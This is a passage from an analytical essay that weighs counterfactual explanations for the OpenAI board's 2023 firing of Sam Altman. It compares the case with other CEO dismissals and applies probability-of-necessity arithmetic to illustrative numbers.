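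But a duty to shareholders changes how much a catastrophe counts. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so a disaster that ruins the company costs them the same, as shareholders, whether or not it also ruins the world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is worth 100 and that removing its chief executive would cost 25. In the p × L model, the loss L can never exceed 100, so directors who consider only shareholders should remove him only if the chance of a ruinous failure is above 25 percent. Directors who count losses to everyone might put L at 1,000 and act at 2.5 percent. If both groups put the chance between 2.5 and 25 percent, they would vote differently even though they agreed about the risk. Real directors also have consciences, and some would resign rather than ignore a danger to the public.

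Firing Altman also put a lot of money at risk, and the directors could have learned more about that risk beforehand. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to close a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees cash out. Within hours of the firing, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman came back. Directors acting for shareholders would have had strong reason to sound out Thrive and Microsoft before they voted. Microsoft, which learned of the plan just moments before the board carried it out, would probably have objected, and Altman would probably have found out about the plan.

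This version also strains the rule of cotenability. Shareholders normally elect the directors who owe them loyalty, so a company with this duty would almost certainly have had investors on its board. The philosopher Jon Elster objected to counterfactuals that our own theories rule out, and thought it nonsensical to ask when engineers would have invented the petrol engine in an America without railways. Fearon answers that the only test is whether the change would bring other changes that affect the outcome, even if the change itself could not have happened. Here it would, because the four directors might have had no majority on a board with two or three investors. With or without investors on the board, Altman probably keeps his job in November, perhaps with an investigation or a quiet search for a successor.

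The directors' beliefs about AI might not have had much effect without OpenAI's mission. A director who fears catastrophe has less reason to remove a profitable chief executive if her duty is to investors, who can lose only what they put in.

### Worried directors and a candid chief executive

In the reverse case, the directors still have their safety concerns and their duty, and Altman sells the same products at the same speed, but he is candid with the board. He warns the directors before ChatGPT comes out. In December 2022 he tells them that the safety panel has not approved two of GPT-4's features, that Microsoft has released a model in India without a completed review, and that he owns the startup fund. He also tells them that he wants Toner to leave.

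The directors had already tolerated those products and that speed. McCauley had been on the board since 2018, and Microsoft had invested another $10 billion in 2023. The man the board chose to replace Altman wanted to keep commercialising the models. If Altman had told the directors about an unapproved feature, they could have told him to withdraw it, and they would have had reason to believe him when he said he had. A board that cannot rely on its chief executive's reports gains little by giving him instructions, which leaves it fewer remedies short of firing him.

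An open conflict about safety is the hardest test for the scenario with a candid Altman. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to the superalignment team, which Sutskever and Leike led. Four people who worked on or closely with the team said it got between 1 and 2 percent. A candid Altman would have offered 2 percent from the start. Sutskever might have been furious, and the independent directors might have taken his side. But they could have ordered a larger share, and if Sutskever had resigned in protest, there would have been no fourth vote to fire Altman. Nobody has testified that the broken promise contributed to the firing, though it probably lowered Sutskever's opinion of Altman.

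If Altman had been frank, he might still have been a bad manager, since Murati complained of panic and shifting priorities as well as contradictions. But setting executives against one another usually requires telling them different things, so many of the memo's complaints would also have disappeared. The rest would have been reasons to coach Altman or hire a strong deputy.

A weakness of this counterfactual is its assumption that Altman could have been candid and otherwise the same. If his success at raising money and keeping rival factions together depended on telling people what they wanted to hear, a candid Altman might have led a smaller company or lost the job years earlier. But if OpenAI is otherwise as it was in 2023, the worried directors almost certainly would not have fired a candid Altman that year, so this version has the clearest answer of the four.

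### An ordinary venture-backed board

Of the four counterfactuals, replacing the directors changes the most. It is also what most people mean when they say a normal board would have acted differently. With so many differences, comparisons with real boards are more useful than imagining what other directors would have done.

The first comparison is with Loopt, a company Altman left Stanford to start, which shared people's phone locations with their friends. In *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey reports that groups of senior employees twice asked Loopt's board to remove him because of his leadership and lack of transparency. The board kept him. A former employee heard that one director had replied that it was Sam's company and they should get back to work. A board member has denied that the attempts were serious.

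Loopt's board is an imperfect comparison. It was an ordinary board that heard similar complaints about Altman and did nothing, but it is unclear what evidence it had. The complaints came from employees, whereas at OpenAI a fellow director made them and brought screenshots. Loopt was also a small company that struggled to find users, and its directors may have thought its young founder was irreplaceable.

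Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he ran until 2019, suggests, however, that a board without safety concerns might also have fired him. By 2018 several partners were frustrated with him and had complained to Paul Graham, the co-founder who had chosen him as his successor. Graham and his wife, Jessica Livingston, spoke to Altman, and he gave up the presidency in 2019. Graham has said publicly that they did not want Altman to leave, only to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. In private, Graham reportedly told colleagues that Altman "had been lying to us all the time". Altman says that nobody fired him.

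If distrust was the real reason Altman left Y Combinator, people with no special duty to protect humanity from AI pushed him out over much the same behaviour. But they were not a board, and Graham says they had no legal power to fire anyone and could apply only moral pressure. Altman's departure was also easier because he had another job waiting. The comparison is not independent of the OpenAI case either, because Sutskever repeated a second-hand version of the Y Combinator story in his memo.

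Venture investors sometimes force out a successful founder. Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive of Uber in 2017 under pressure from investors who cited concerns about his ethics. By then, months of public scandal had made keeping him damaging to the company. Altman, by contrast, was one of the most admired executives in the industry in November 2023, and OpenAI's investors wanted him back almost at once. Reid Hoffman's search for embezzlement or sexual harassment suggests that an investor might have wanted to see an offence of that kind before voting to remove Altman.

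A more experienced board might also have decided differently. Sue Yoon, a former OpenAI director, said the board was made up of "J.V. people", meaning a school's second-string team, who had "never done anything". Veteran directors would probably have hired a law firm, told the main investors and lined up a successor before firing Altman, and each step would have given him time to win somebody over.

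### Boards that acted on dishonesty

In August 2010 the directors of Hewlett-Packard, the computer maker, forced out Mark Hurd, a chief executive whom investors admired. A former marketing contractor had accused him of sexual harassment. The company's investigation did not support that charge, but it found that inaccurate expense reports had concealed his relationship with her. HP's shares fell about 8 percent the next trading day, and within weeks Oracle had hired him for a senior job.

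The case closely resembles OpenAI's. HP's directors removed a successful chief executive mainly because they no longer trusted him, and another large technology company quickly hired him. The directors acted without any concern about catastrophic risk. But they had a harassment claim that could have led to a lawsuit and documents that showed a breach of written rules, and HP's employees did not threaten to leave with Hurd.

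Scott Thompson left his job as Yahoo's chief executive in May 2012, after about four months, when Daniel Loeb, an activist investor, pointed out that his official biography credited him with a computer science degree he did not have. Thompson's falsehood was narrower than the pattern Sutskever alleged, but anyone could check it with a phone call, and he had few achievements at Yahoo to weigh against it.

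These cases show that ordinary boards can part with a chief executive over dishonesty. They don't show how often this happens, because boards that hear such complaints and do nothing rarely make the news. The consultancy Strategy&, part of PwC, tracks chief executive departures at the world's 2,500 largest listed companies. It found that of those forced out by their boards in 2018, 39 percent went over ethical lapses, 35 percent over financial performance and 13 percent over conflicts with the board or activist investors. It was the first year in which ethical lapses were the most common reason. That category covers fraud, bribery and sexual misconduct, so only some of these people had misled their directors. The figures also leave out chief executives who misbehaved and kept their jobs.

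*Scoundrels in the C-Suite* (2016), by David Larcker and Brian Tayan of Stanford University, comes closer to a usable dismissal rate. It covers 38 cases between 2000 and 2015 in which a chief executive's bad behaviour reached the press. About a third involved lying to the board or shareholders about a personal matter. The chief executive eventually lost the job in 58 percent of the 38 cases. The rate is probably lower for private complaints like the ones about Altman, since bad publicity itself gives a board a reason to act.

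### What OpenAI's next board decided

The board that took over in late November 2023 considered the same conduct by Altman and kept him. Its lawyers had far more evidence than the four directors who fired him had seen. When OpenAI announced the result of the WilmerHale review in March 2024, it said that the previous board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible, because conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one.

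Adam D'Angelo voted to remove Altman in November, and in March he belonged to a board that declared full confidence in Altman. Nothing on record suggests that he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty, but by then he had seen more than 700 employees threaten to leave over the removal. The new directors had the same duty to the mission as the old ones, so that duty alone cannot explain why the two boards decided differently.

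The new members were not a neutral sample of directors. During the negotiations, Altman had texted Satya Nadella to propose a board of Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive and Taylor handling the investigation. McCauley testified that when OpenAI had earlier considered Taylor for a seat, she had worried about his deference to Altman. The investigators reportedly focused largely on looking for clear crimes, and a person close to the review said that it did not find Altman to be a model of integrity. A board that asks whether it must remove a chief executive will keep many that it would be justified in dismissing. The second board's decision is therefore good evidence that the consequences of removing Altman mattered, but it is poor evidence of how the first board's beliefs affected its decision.

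### From comparisons to a probability

Suppose somebody did collect data on enough comparable boards. In *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), the computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out how much data on many cases can reveal about a single one. They studied the "probability of necessity", the chance that an outcome would not have happened without some factor, given that both occurred.

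Imagine 100 boards that worry about catastrophic AI and face a chief executive like Altman, and another 100 that face the same conduct without the worry. These numbers are invented. Sixty of the worried boards remove him, and 20 of the others do. If the two groups are alike in every other way, then about 20 of the worried boards would have removed him even without their worry. At most, those 20 are all among the 60 that did. That leaves at least 40 removals out of 60, or two thirds, in which the concern was necessary:

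(0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 2/3

Two thirds is a minimum because some of the 20 boards might have kept him when they were worried. A director may keep a chief executive she distrusts because she fears that his staff will follow him to a less careful company. If all 20 boards kept him when worried, the concern would have been necessary in all 60 removals. If worry never makes a board more lenient, the figure is exactly two thirds.

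The result is very sensitive to what the worried boards would have done without the worry:

| Removals per 100 worried boards | Removals per 100 of the same boards without the worry | Smallest share of removals in which the concern was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 83 percent |
| 60 | 20 | 67 percent |
| 60 | 30 | 50 percent |
| 60 | 40 | 33 percent |
| 60 | 50 | 17 percent |

We can be sure that safety concerns were more likely than not necessary for the firing only if boards with those concerns would fire the CEO more than twice as often as boards without them. American courts have used the same rule in product liability cases. In 1995 a federal appeals court required families who blamed Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, for birth defects to show that it had more than doubled the risk.

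The arithmetic is sound, but each of its assumptions is doubtful in OpenAI's case. One is that boards worried about safety resemble other boards in everything else that affects removal. Fearon points out that statistical comparisons of real cases also rely on counterfactuals, because they assume that the other causes would have been the same if the factor under study had been different. But OpenAI's three independent directors held no equity, no investors sat on the board, and Sutskever thought the board inexperienced. Those features could make a board quicker to fire someone whatever it thinks about AI. If they raised the removal rate for unworried boards of the same kind from 20 to 40, the minimum would fall from two thirds to one third.

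The real firing rates are also unknown. No one has collected data on boards that fear their own company's product could end civilisation, and OpenAI's may be the only such board to have faced this decision. For ordinary boards, the nearest figure is Larcker and Tayan's 58 percent removal rate. If that rate held for private complaints, the minimum probability that the firing depended on safety concerns would be only 42 percent, even if worried boards always removed the chief executive. If ordinary boards rarely remove chief executives over such complaints, as when Loopt's directors kept Altman, the minimum could be close to 100 percent.

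An average can also be wrong for a particular case. Suppose that 30 of the 60 removals followed a memo about lying and the other 30 followed a quarrel over a dangerous product. The concern might have been necessary in 10 of the first group and all of the second, which still makes 40 out of 60. Anyone who had read Sutskever's memo should then use the first group's rate of one third instead of the overall two thirds.

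The same calculation works for candor. If worried boards remove 60 of every 100 chief executives who mislead them but only two of every 100 honest ones, the lack of candor was necessary in at least 97 percent of the removals of misleading executives. That figure and the two thirds for safety add up to more than 100 percent because most of these invented boards needed both factors to act.
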